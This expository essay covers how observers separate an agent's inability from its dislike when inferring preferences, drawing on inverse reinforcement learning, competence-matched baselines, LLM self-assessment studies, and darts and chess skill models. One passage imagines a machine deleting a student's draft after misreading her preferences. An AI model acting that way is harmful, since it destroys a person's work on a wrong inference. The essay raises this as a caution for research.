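A penalty and a constraint can often explain the same record of behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two paths to a goal. The shorter path earns 10 and passes through a certain state, while the longer path earns 9 and avoids it. An expert always takes the longer path. The state may be impassable, or the expert may dislike it enough to act as if it carried a penalty slightly above 1, say 1.5. Both explanations predict this choice. If the longer path later earns only 8, an expert who dislikes the state will switch to the shorter path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an expert who cannot pass through the state will keep to the longer path.

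The observer had to know that the paths were worth 10 and 9 to draw any conclusion from the original record. Liu and colleagues note that constraint-inference methods usually assume that the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations. That assumption is reasonable for a robot on a delivery route, but harder to justify when the observer is trying to find out the reward.

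### Watching the agent in other environments

Changing what the paths are worth separated the explanations in that example. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how far this approach can go when the observer chooses the environments. A reward can be ambiguous for two reasons. The ambiguity is representational if the candidate rewards differ only in their units, like prices in dollars and cents, or by a constant. It is experimental if the candidates differ in other ways but the environment never forces the agent to show which one it has.

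An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x illustrates experimental ambiguity. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. Rearranging the walls shows that it does like y, and a further rearrangement shows that it will go to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

If the observer has complete control over where each action leads, Amin and Singh can find the agent's whole reward, apart from its units and an added constant. They first identify the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. At each other state, they then offer it a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is equally willing to stay or to take a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst, the current state's reward lies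 30% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's.

The observer can find this point quickly by adjusting the odds step by step, and can test many states in the same experiment. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the required precision.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of the many analyses they tried misestimated the value of at least one square by more than 5, and they remedied this by choosing more mazes.

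Complete control would also remove many kinds of inability. The observer can put the agent one action away from the room, so it doesn't have to work a door handle or plan a detour. But Amin and Singh's inferences assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. From each choice they conclude that the chosen option is worth at least as much as the rejected one. This conclusion is wrong if the agent doesn't know where an action leads or repeats a habit from elsewhere. More experiments then produce more wrong conclusions, perhaps all with the same bias. Armstrong and Mindermann say that imperfect agents add another kind of ambiguity, which watching the agent in many tasks won't necessarily remove.

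Random slips are less of a problem than systematic mistakes, provided that they follow the noisy-choice model. Suppose the observer adds a bonus s for entering the room. The formula becomes P(enter) = 1/(1 + exp(β(Δ − s))), so β and Δ no longer appear only as a product. The two programs that looked identical without a bonus now behave quite differently:

| Bonus for entering | Precise, mild dislike (β = 10, Δ = 0.5) | Erratic, strong dislike (β = 1, Δ = 5) | Locked out |
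|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 50% | 0% |

The bonus at which a program enters half the time gives Δ, and β determines how sharply the entry rate rises around that point. As with any attempt to raise the stakes, the bonus has to matter to the program and be large enough. The program's β also has to stay the same as the bonus grows.

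### Learning the agent's limits from other tasks

An observer can try to learn how the agent plans, rather than assume a value for β, by watching it in tasks where its goal is already known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. Some agents were optimal, and others had built-in flaws. For instance, myopic agents could see only nearby rewards, and overconfident agents underestimated the chance of slipping into a dangerous square. Each agent also had a version that chose noisily.

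The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples of an agent's policies, paired with the rewards it was pursuing, to learn how that agent turned rewards into actions. They then gave the network 1,000 policies without the rewards and used it to infer them. They calculated how much of the maximum true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. The average across all the agents was 89.5%, compared with 79.7% when they trained the same kind of network to assume a noisily rational agent and 67.0% when they trained it to assume an optimal one.

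Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one but worse than assuming the right one. For optimal agents, the learned planner scored 86.9%, while an exact optimal planner scored 98.1%. The exact planner scored only 8.7% when the agent was optimal apart from random noise. Shah and colleagues attribute much of the learned planner's loss to the neural network, which only approximates planning, so better networks might narrow the gap.

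They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. This worked when the network started by imitating an optimal agent and then adjusted, and the average score was 86.4%. Without that starting point, the score dropped to 2.6%. Yet the network that inferred these useless rewards predicted agents' actions better. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the network that had started from optimal behaviour. This result is very like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice, because a model can predict behaviour well and still be almost completely wrong about what the agent wants. Predictive accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an observer has separated ability from preference.

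Both versions assume that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. The version with known rewards also needs the observer to be right about what the agent wanted in the training tasks, and the other needs the agent to be close to optimal. Shah and colleagues point out that people may well have different biases in different tasks. If a program avoids a room, the observer would have to assume that it would handle that room's door the same way it handles doors it has no preference about. Measuring a language model's capability on subtasks relies on a similar assumption.

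Joint inference estimates an agent's limits and its preferences at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who used Bayesian inference to identify specific planning flaws, such as short-sightedness, while inferring what the agent wanted. In Bayesian inference, the observer gives each possible explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely that explanation makes the data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

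Suppose three explanations for the empty room are equally probable at first: the program is precise and locked out, precise with a mild dislike of the room (β = 10, Δ = 0.5), or erratic with a strong dislike of it (β = 1, Δ = 5). After 100 runs without a visit, the locked door has a probability of about 49%, and each of the dislikes has about 25%.

The observer then watches the program make 20 choices elsewhere, each between two paths known to differ in value by 1, and it picks the better path every time. A precise program would almost certainly do this, but an erratic one would have only about a 0.2% chance of doing so. The probability of the locked door is now about 66%, that of the mild dislike about 34%, and that of the erratic explanation close to zero. The choices elsewhere showed that the program is precise, so any dislike must be mild, but they didn't help the observer distinguish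 a mild dislike from a locked door.

Joint inference can only choose among explanations the observer has listed, and it assumes that the program's β is the same in both places. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that people underestimate how long things take. But if the only flaw the observer has listed is a preference for immediate rewards, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

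### When the observer doesn't know the options

Economists have a closely related problem when they use purchases to estimate what people want. Sales records show what each shopper bought, but not her choice set, the options she noticed and considered. For example, they wouldn't show that the shopper who took the expensive peanuts did so because she saw no others.

For a single product, the share of shoppers who buy it is a × q, where a is the share who notice it and q is the share of those who then choose it. If 5% of shoppers buy the peanuts, half of all shoppers may notice them and a tenth of those choose them, or a tenth may notice them and half of those choose them. As with β and Δ, the data determine only the product. More generally, the probability of a purchase is the average of its probabilities under each possible choice set, weighted by how often shoppers have that set. Many combinations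 of tastes and choice sets give the same average.

One remedy is to find something that affects what people notice but not what they like. For example, a shop could move the peanuts to a prominent display by the entrance. If the share of shoppers who buy them rises from 5% to 10%, then 10% of shoppers want the peanuts and only half of those noticed them before. This assumes that everyone sees the display and that it doesn't make the peanuts more attractive. Another remedy is to assume the choice sets, for example by supposing that every shopper considers everything on the shelf, but this again makes the baseline too skilled.

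A program that doesn't know a door exists is in the same position as the shopper. Showing it the door may reveal whether it wants to go in, as long as it doesn't take the demonstration as an instruction.

### How accurate the model of the agent's limits has to be

All these methods have to model the agent's limits, and no model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate studied how much such errors matter. They found that an error in β is fairly harmless, for the reasons above, but an error about what the agent's actions lead to is much more dangerous. Getting an agent's inabilities wrong is often an error of the second kind. For example, a program that is bad with handles will often try to open a door and fail.

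Suppose that pressing the handle opens the door half the time, and that the program is indifferent to pressing it. Its behaviour shows only that pressing has an average value of zero. The program may be indifferent to both outcomes, or it may value an open door at +100 and a stuck one at −100. An observer who wrongly believes that the handle works 51% of the time can fit the same behaviour with values of +98 and −102. At the true rate of 50%, those values make pressing worth −2 on average, so anyone using them would wrongly expect the program to avoid the handle.

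The observer could equally have inferred that both outcomes are worth zero, and the mistake would then have done no harm. Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that, for all the standard models of behaviour, an observer who is even slightly wrong about the effects of actions has no guarantee of an error below 0.5. They find the same for small mistakes about how much the agent discounts future rewards, which would affect an observer who misjudges how far ahead an agent can plan.

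These are worst cases, and ordinary errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate mention experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. So an imperfect measurement of an agent's abilities is probably still worth having, but an observer can't assume that a small mistake in it will have only a small effect.

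## How is a competence-matched null built?

Suppose a program starts each run of a game between two exits that give the same reward. The near exit is always open. The far exit is behind five doors in a row, each with four buttons, only one of which opens the door. Markings on each door show which button works, but they are hard to read, and pressing a wrong button ends the run with no reward.

Two programs play this game 200 times each, and each reaches the far exit in 8 runs, or 4%. The weaker program presses the correct button at 60% of doors and the stronger one at 95%. To tell whether either program dislikes the far exit, an observer needs a reference policy to compare them with.

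### Four reference policies

A uniformly random policy picks every action by chance. In this game it heads for the far exit half the time but gets all five buttons right only about once in a thousand tries, so it arrives in 0.05% of runs. Comparing an agent with this policy shows whether the agent's behaviour differs from chance. Both programs arrive about 80 times as often as the random policy, but this is not evidence that they like the far exit, since they are also better at reading doors.

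An unlimited optimum is the policy of a player that never makes a mistake. The two exits are equally good for such a player, so it could split its runs evenly and reach the far exit in 50% of them. An observer who used this policy as a null would conclude that both programs dislike the far exit.

The best policy at the agent's capability level collects as much reward as the agent's skill allows. A player that sometimes presses wrong buttons collects more reward at the near exit, so this policy always goes there. Everitt and colleagues use the comparison to show whether an agent makes full use of its skill, with the random policy as the zero of their scale. By this standard, both programs go to the far exit too often. But an agent with no preference about the far exit might also go there occasionally, because it is careless or doesn't know how often it makes mistakes.

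An indifferent policy at the agent's capability level shares the agent's skill, its other preferences and its way of choosing, but attaches no value of its own to the far exit. We assume for now that the programs look only at the pay and ignore their chances of pressing a wrong button. An indifferent program tries the far exit half the time. It reaches that exit in 0.5 × 0.6<sup>5</sup> = 3.9% of runs with the weaker program's skill, and in 0.5 × 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 38.7% with the stronger program's skill.

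| Reference policy | What the comparison shows | Arrivals, weaker program's skill | Arrivals, stronger program's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Whether behaviour has any direction | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Unlimited optimum | Distance from perfect play | 50% | 50% |
| Best at the capability level | Whether the agent uses its full skill | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent at the capability level | Whether the agent avoids or seeks the region | 3.9% | 38.7% |

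The weaker program's 4% is what we would expect from indifference, while the stronger program reaches the far exit about a tenth as often as it would if it were indifferent. Only a comparison with the indifferent policy supports this conclusion, because that policy differs from the agent only in the preference in question. Nominal models serve a similar purpose in constraint inference, though often without a separate test of the agent's skill.

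The figure of one half also needs evidence, because a program might habitually turn left and the far exit might be on the right. Arghal and colleagues checked for such habits by reflecting, rotating and transposing their grids and by swapping the start and the goal, none of which changes how hard a grid is. They found no significant differences in how well the language model navigated. In the exit game, the observer could swap the two sides between runs, or replace the far exit with one the program is known not to care about and see how often the program goes there.

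### Measuring skills and combining them

The observer first tests the component skills on tasks that don't involve reaching the far exit, for example with practice doors that lead nowhere. The practice doors have to be about as hard as the real ones. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, the language model chose optimal moves less often when there were more walls or the goal was farther away. A test on short, easy routes would overestimate its skill on long ones.

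The next step is to combine the measured skills into a simulated agent. For five equally hard doors, multiplication is enough, but most tasks have no such formula. To predict how tall a tower a model could build, Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors in estimating the heights of single blocks. In each simulated run, they added randomly chosen errors from this record to the true heights, then stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. A null for avoidance must also make the choice between exits indifferent, so the simulated program flips a coin to choose an exit and then tries the doors with the measured skill. The simulation also needs the same time limit as the real run. Arghal and colleagues stopped a run once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, and a simulation without that limit would predict too many arrivals.

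Multiplying step skills assumes that every step is equally reliable and that one step doesn't affect the next. An agent with step reliability p then completes H steps with probability p<sup>H</sup>, and its chance of success falls to half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps. This is about 14 steps at 95% reliability and 69 at 99%, so a small error in measuring step skill can greatly change the prediction for a long route. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives a formula of this kind but finds that language models' step accuracy doesn't stay constant over long tasks.

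The product of the success rates on a task's separate parts can be too high or too low as a prediction for the whole task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, since an agent may recover from an error, and errors may also lead to more errors. It reports that in repeated runs of one set of tasks, a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls went with a 22.7-point rise in departures at the next call. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent software tasks. For chains of two segments, the product matched the observed success rate of about 84%, but for chains of 20 segments, it predicted 41.4% and the agents succeeded in 74.4%. Part of that gap may be real competence, and part may come from grading, because a chain didn't have to pass every check that the separate segments had to pass.

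An error of this size could reverse the conclusion about the weaker program. Suppose the program can undo one wrong press at each door and try again, but the observer overlooked this. Its reliability per door is then 84%. An indifferent program with that reliability would reach the far exit in 20.9% of runs, so the weaker program's rate of 4% would be evidence that it dislikes that exit.

Testing the whole route at once avoids the multiplication. The observer tells the program to take the far exit and counts how often it gets there. But a program that dislikes the far exit may not try its best, and the observer would mistake the dislike for a lack of skill. This is less likely with practice doors because they don't lead to the region in question.

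### Attaching an interval

The measured skill and the observed visits both come from limited samples. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The textbook method assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this method fails with small samples. If a program never reaches the far exit in 50 runs, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, as if the observer were certain it never would. The Wilson score interval, one of the methods the same paper recommends, is 0% to 7.1%. In simulations of yes-or-no outcomes, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval did best.

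For 8 arrivals in 200 runs, the Wilson interval is 2.0% to 7.7%. Suppose the observer estimated each program's skill from 100 practice doors, and the weaker program opened 60 while the stronger opened 95. The weaker program's true reliability is then between about 50% and 69%, so the null predicts an arrival rate between 1.6% and 7.9%. For the stronger program, the null predicts between 28% and 45%. The weaker program's arrival rate is consistent with its predicted range, but the stronger program's is far outside its own.

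Checking whether intervals overlap is a rough method. A more careful one is to draw a reliability that is plausible given the practice data, simulate 200 indifferent runs with it, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of simulations with 8 or fewer arrivals shows how surprising the record would be if the program were indifferent, allowing for uncertainty about its skill.

### What a weak agent's absence can show

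If the weaker program plays only 50 runs, it has about a 14% chance of never reaching the far exit even if it is indifferent. No result from those 50 runs could therefore count as evidence of avoidance at the usual 5% threshold. Meeting that threshold would take 76 runs without an arrival, or about 990 if the route had ten doors.

Partial avoidance is harder still to detect. Suppose the weaker program dislikes the far exit enough to try it in a quarter of runs instead of half. With 200 runs, a test at the 5% threshold would detect this only about 45% of the time. It would almost certainly detect the same change in the stronger program, because the change removes about 39 expected arrivals there, compared with about 4 in the weaker program.

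### Attempts and completions

The observer can detect avoidance in a weak agent much sooner by recording attempts as well as arrivals. An indifferent program tries the far exit in about 25 of 50 runs, however badly it reads the doors, and has about a 3% chance of trying it in 18 or fewer. Counting attempts also makes the two programs' records quite different, because to reach the far exit 8 times, the weaker program probably tried about 100 times and the stronger one about 10.

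Here, any turn towards the far exit counts as an attempt, whether or not the first door opens. Counting only runs that got past the first door would again make the weaker program seem less interested than it is. Recording where and how each attempt ended also helps to distinguish a program that fails by pressing a wrong button at the third door from one that chooses to stop there and walk back.

Attempts don't settle the matter alone, because a program that knows its own skill has a good reason to take the near exit. The weaker program gets through all five doors in only 7.8% of attempts. If each exit pays 1, the far exit is worth 0.078 to it on average and the near exit is worth 1. It could like both exits equally and still never try the far one. The null therefore has to state what the agent knows about itself and how closely it acts on this knowledge. With the noisy-choice model and a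 rationality parameter of β = 5, the predictions change a good deal:

| How an indifferent program chooses | Weaker: tries | Weaker: arrives | Stronger: tries | Stronger: arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its chances of failing | 50% | 3.9% | 50% | 38.7% |
| Knows its chances, chooses noisily (β = 5) | 1.0% | 0.08% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Knows its chances, always takes the better exit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

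The stronger program's 4% is evidence of dislike only in the first two cases. If the program knows its chances and always acts on them, no dislike is needed to explain why it rarely reached the far exit, and the puzzle is why it went there at all. The weaker program's 4% looks like attraction in the last two cases, but the program may just be overconfident. A program that opens 60% of doors but thinks it opens 95% would try the far exit in 24.4% of runs and reach it in 1.9%.

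Overconfidence seems common in language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving. Before each contract, the model estimated its chances and then accepted or declined, so the experiment recorded willingness separately from success. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, which is close to ideal, whereas GPT 4.1's rate hardly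 changed.

Sonnet 3.5 probably solved fewer tasks as the contracts went on, and the setup suggests that it had learned from its failures to be more careful about what it took on. This is a simpler explanation than a loss of interest in programming, which an observer who counted only solved tasks might have inferred. A null for this model would need to include both beliefs that change with experience and a similar caution about risk. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its estimates of its own chances of success, which Barkan and colleagues take as a sign of risk aversion.

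In one study, models' decisions were consistent with maximizing expected utility, given their own estimates of their chances of success. This suggests that someone building a null can use a model's stated estimates to predict what it will attempt. A model's stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides its choices, but it predicted those choices well here.

A model's beliefs can also change during a task. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after each step of a longer software task, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. If a model like this often turned back at the third door, loss of confidence would be an unlikely explanation, and the observer would have more reason to suspect dislike.

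### Stating a capability level

A list of step reliabilities is one way to describe how capable an agent is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a more general one, which they use to prove that any agent able to pursue a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They describe a "bounded" agent by a failure rate δ and a goal depth n, which is the largest number of sub-goals that it has to achieve in sequence. For every goal up to that depth,

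P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy succeeds).

Passing five doors is a goal of depth 5, and a perfect player always manages it. The stronger program passes them in 77.4% of attempts, so it meets the definition for this goal with δ = 0.23. The weaker program needs δ = 0.92. The definition compares the agent with the best possible policy in the same environment, so obstacles that would stop any policy don't count against the agent.

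The definition gives only a lower bound on competence. An agent that satisfies it with δ = 0.23 may be much better than that, so the null predicts at least 38.7% arrivals for an indifferent program that ignores its chances. If the program arrives in 4% of runs, the evidence of avoidance stands, because greater skill would make inability an even less likely explanation. But a lower bound can't show that an agent stays away because it is unable to get there. An observer who knows only that δ is at most 0.92 would also need an upper limit on the agent's skill to tell whether 4% is what an indifferent agent would manage or far less.

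The inequality has to hold for every goal up to the stated depth, so complete failure at a single goal makes it useless. Richens and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments where agents moved among 20 states with five available actions. Many agents did well on average, but every agent failed completely at some goals, which forces δ to 1. The researchers therefore also used the average failure rate over a set of goals. An average is easier to measure, but it may hide an agent's complete failure on the one route that leads to the region.

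They also describe a version in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. This is useful for a null because predicting what the agent will attempt requires a model of its beliefs about the doors, while predicting how often it will arrive requires a model of the real doors. If a program wrongly believes that a corridor is blocked, an indifferent copy of it should believe the same.

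### Comparison with random behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that needs no capability test. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

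For each average reward that an agent could obtain, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, to assume as little as possible about the agent. In the standard kind of environment, these are the policies of the noisy-choice model, one for each value of β, and they range from clumsy to perfect. MacDermott and colleagues then find the β that best predicts the agent's actions and calculate the average log probability that its policy assigns to them. The score is this average minus the same average for a uniformly random policy.

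In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. A coin flip's average is −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

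Because the method tries every β, it can detect goals in clumsy agents as well as skilled ones, but it doesn't separate clumsiness from lack of interest. A mouse that always wants the cheese but mistakes its direction in a fifth of runs scores 0.19. A mouse with a perfect nose that goes after the cheese in 60% of runs and wanders at random in the rest gets the same score, because it also ends up at the cheese 80% of the time. The score depends heavily on performance. In MacDermott and colleagues' tests on a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, a good policy's score fell towards zero as they made it act at random more often.

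MEG can also mislead an observer about avoidance. In its basic form, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. As a fix, MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative when the agent does worse than the random policy. This wouldn't help in the exit game. With the far exit as the goal, both programs do better than the random policy, so both scores are positive. The stronger program would count as pursuing the far exit, even though it gets there far less often than an indifferent program that ignored its chances.

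### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticizes MEG with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid contains no cheese, so every path is as good as any other, and a mouse that wanders looks the same as one searching for cheese. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are identical. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it runs.

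MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero when an agent's decisions can't affect the goal, which seems to cover at least the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a zero in the no-cheese case doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, because no behaviour could score higher there. They add that whether a mouse "affects" its fate near a black hole depends on how one models the situation, since its choices do lead through different states.

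They suggest that conditioning on capability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with such cases, including the stone and the black hole. It works most clearly for the stone. A null agent with a mouse's legs would often reach the cheese, so an observer who compared the stone with it would conclude that the stone dislikes cheese. A null agent with the stone's abilities stays where it is, as the stone does, so the comparison gives no reason to think the stone likes or dislikes cheese.

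Conditioning on capability helps with the black hole only if "capability" includes what the agent can bring about in its surroundings. The mouse's legs and nose work, but no mouse could escape. A simulated mouse in the same grid always ends up in the hole, so the real mouse's arrival isn't evidence that it wanted to go there.

Matching the null agent's competence to the mouse's doesn't resolve the case where the grid has no cheese, because lack of skill isn't the mouse's problem there. The null agent wanders, and so would a mouse that wants cheese, so measuring the mouse's abilities more accurately won't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the observer has to put some cheese in the grid.

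The presence of other agents also makes a null harder to build. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese and watch each other move. If one of them runs the wrong way, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. A null for this mouse would have to include a model of its rival, including the rival's own model of the mouse, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

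Rajcic and Søgaard object more broadly that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, even if the null correctly represents the stronger program's skill and self-knowledge, the missing arrivals could be due to a dislike of the exit itself, of long corridors or of pressing buttons. Putting the near exit behind five similar doors would help to distinguish these. If the program then chose the two exits equally often, it would have no particular dislike of the far exit.

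## What have skill-limited baselines shown about people and animals?

The programs in the exit game had one skill that mattered, and the observer could measure it on practice doors. People and animals are harder to test, but researchers have built skill-limited baselines for darts players, chess players and wild animals. Most of these researchers wanted to give advice on aiming, model human play or map habitats, but their baselines also help to separate inability from disinclination.

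### Where a bad darts player should aim

The highest-scoring part of a dartboard is the triple 20, a thin strip worth 60 points. Suppose someone plays for points every week but almost never hits it. An observer who assumed she had perfect aim would expect her to hit it with every dart, and would have to explain her record by inferring that she strongly dislikes the triple 20.

Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, in *A Statistician Plays Darts*, work out where a player should aim, given how accurately she throws. In their simplest model, her darts land in a bell-shaped pattern around the point she aims at, equally wide in every direction. One number, the scatter σ, describes the width, and half of her darts land within about 1.2σ of the target. If she aims at a point p, her expected score is

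E(p) = ∫ f<sub>σ</sub>(z − p) s(z) dz,

where s(z) is the score at point z and f<sub>σ</sub>(z − p) is the probability density of a dart landing there. This is the average score of the area around p, with more weight on the points she is more likely to hit. Calculating it for every p gives a map of the board, and the highest point on the map is her best target.

The triple 20 lies between the 1 and the 5, so a near miss can lose many points. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, recomputed the best target for a wide range of scatter (σ). The best target stays in the triple 20 until σ reaches 16 mm, then jumps to the triple 19, on the opposite side of the board. With more scatter, it moves through the 7 and the 16 towards the bullseye. The blogger mjc239, in *Analysing the standard dartboard*, puts the jump at about 17 mm and gives an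 expected score of 15.8 points per dart for a player with a scatter of 25 mm.

That player should aim near the triple 19, where she will almost never hit the triple 20 by accident. A baseline that assumes she has this skill and neither likes nor dislikes the triple 20 itself therefore predicts that she will avoid the most valuable target on the board. Fairly good players can also do better by aiming away from the most valuable target. On a Quadro board, which has an extra ring worth four times the segment's number, mjc239 finds that a player with a scatter between 8.5 mm and about 17 mm should aim for the triple 20 instead of the quadruple 20.

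This baseline is the best policy at the player's capability level, so it assumes that she wants only points and knows how widely her darts scatter. But Tibshirani and colleagues remark that most real players aim for the triple 20 whatever their skill. An article in The Conversation reports that a poor player who does this averages 10.2 points per dart, compared with 12.8 for throwing at random. Judged against the baseline, such a player seems fond of the triple 20, but she may overestimate her aim or just be copying the professionals.

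We can infer little about a darts player's preferences from her choice of target if her scatter is close to the level at which the best target changes, because the two targets are then worth nearly the same to her. Füllgraf and Gemmer find that choosing the best target gains at most about 7.5 points per three darts over always aiming for the triple 20.

### Bad aim or a bad target

Tibshirani and colleagues measure a player's scatter, σ, by asking her to throw about 50 darts at the bullseye and write down the scores. An algorithm then finds the σ that makes those scores most likely. Tibshirani's program for this calculation, *simpleEM*, includes 100 of his own throws as example data. Fourteen of them hit the inner or outer bull, which together form a circle with a radius of about 16 mm. That count alone implies a scatter of about 29 mm, so under the model the triple 20 was not his best target.

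The observer chooses the target in this test, so a player's taste in targets can't affect the result as long as she aims where she was told. But her scatter also has to be the same across the board and in every direction, and it often isn't. The throwing motion usually makes darts spread more vertically than horizontally. When the vertical scatter is twice the horizontal scatter, Füllgraf and Gemmer find that the triple 20 remains the best target until the horizontal scatter reaches 1.8 cm. When the horizontal scatter is larger, the best target changes at a vertical scatter of only 0.9 cm. A baseline with a single scatter value would therefore predict the wrong target for some players.

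Professionals practise particular targets, so *Play Like the Pros?* (2020) models their accuracy as depending on where they aim. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) compares two imaginary players. One hits every triple he aims at 37.75% of the time. The other is identical except that he hits 45.3% of his attempts at the triple 20 and 30.2% at the triple 17. His average over those two targets is the same as the first player's, but he would win about 70% of long matches between them. An observer who knew only his average would overestimate his skill at the triple 17, and might take his avoidance of it for dislike. The observer might be partly right, since the player may be bad at the triple 17 because he never cared to practise it.

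Beginners' skill also changes during measurement. *Darts Analysis* (2025) studies a tournament of amateurs, many of whom had hardly thrown a dart before, and warns that their early misses could make them look less accurate than they had become.

Match records are harder to interpret than test throws because nobody writes down the targets. A dart in the 5 may be a bad throw at the 20 or a good throw at the 5. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) notes that earlier methods for estimating darts players' accuracy assumed a known target. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) drops that assumption and distinguishes execution skill, how precisely an agent carries out the action it selects, from decision-making skill, how well it selects actions.

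If an observer assumes that a player always picks the best target, the observer will mistake her badly chosen targets for bad throws. One of Archibald and Nieves-Rivera's methods drops this assumption and uses Bayesian inference to estimate her skill at choosing targets together with her skill at hitting them, called execution skill. In their experiments, this made the estimates of execution skill more accurate and less dependent on how the agents made decisions. They also applied their methods to Major League Baseball pitchers.

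Separating execution from decision-making is useful for preference inference, but it doesn't distinguish poor decisions from decisions that serve other preferences. Suppose a darts player throws accurately but never aims at the 19 because she dislikes the number. A method that scores her decisions by points alone would presumably rate them poorly, even though she is choosing well by her own standards.

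### A weakened engine and a weak player

Chess programs, known as engines, have been stronger than any human since about 2005, so websites usually make them beatable by limiting how many moves ahead they can search. An observer who wants to know why a club player never plays a certain kind of move might consider using a weakened engine as the baseline.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether weakened chess engines play like weak human players. They used games from Lichess, a chess website where the average rating is 1525. For each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, they drew 10,000 games between players in that band, leaving out most memorized openings and moves made in a rush. This gave about 500,000 positions per band. They counted how often an engine chose the move the person had played.

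Fifteen versions of Stockfish, then the computer chess world champion, searched between 1 and 15 levels deep and matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version was best at predicting the strongest players. The strongest version was usually the best predictor even of weak players, although it plays far better chess than they do.

The researchers also tried Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, using weaker versions from earlier in its training. The strongest version matched up to 46% of the human players' moves, but no version was much better at matching one skill level than the others. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

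McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that Stockfish gets weaker in a largely different way from people. This is plausibly because even a shallow search checks the possible moves systematically and evaluates the resulting positions by rules that experts wrote. A beginner can overlook a bishop on the far side of the board, which such a search would hardly ever do. But a beginner may also follow a simple plan that runs more moves ahead than the weakened engine can search. The two might therefore win equally often against the same opponents and still make mistakes in quite different positions.

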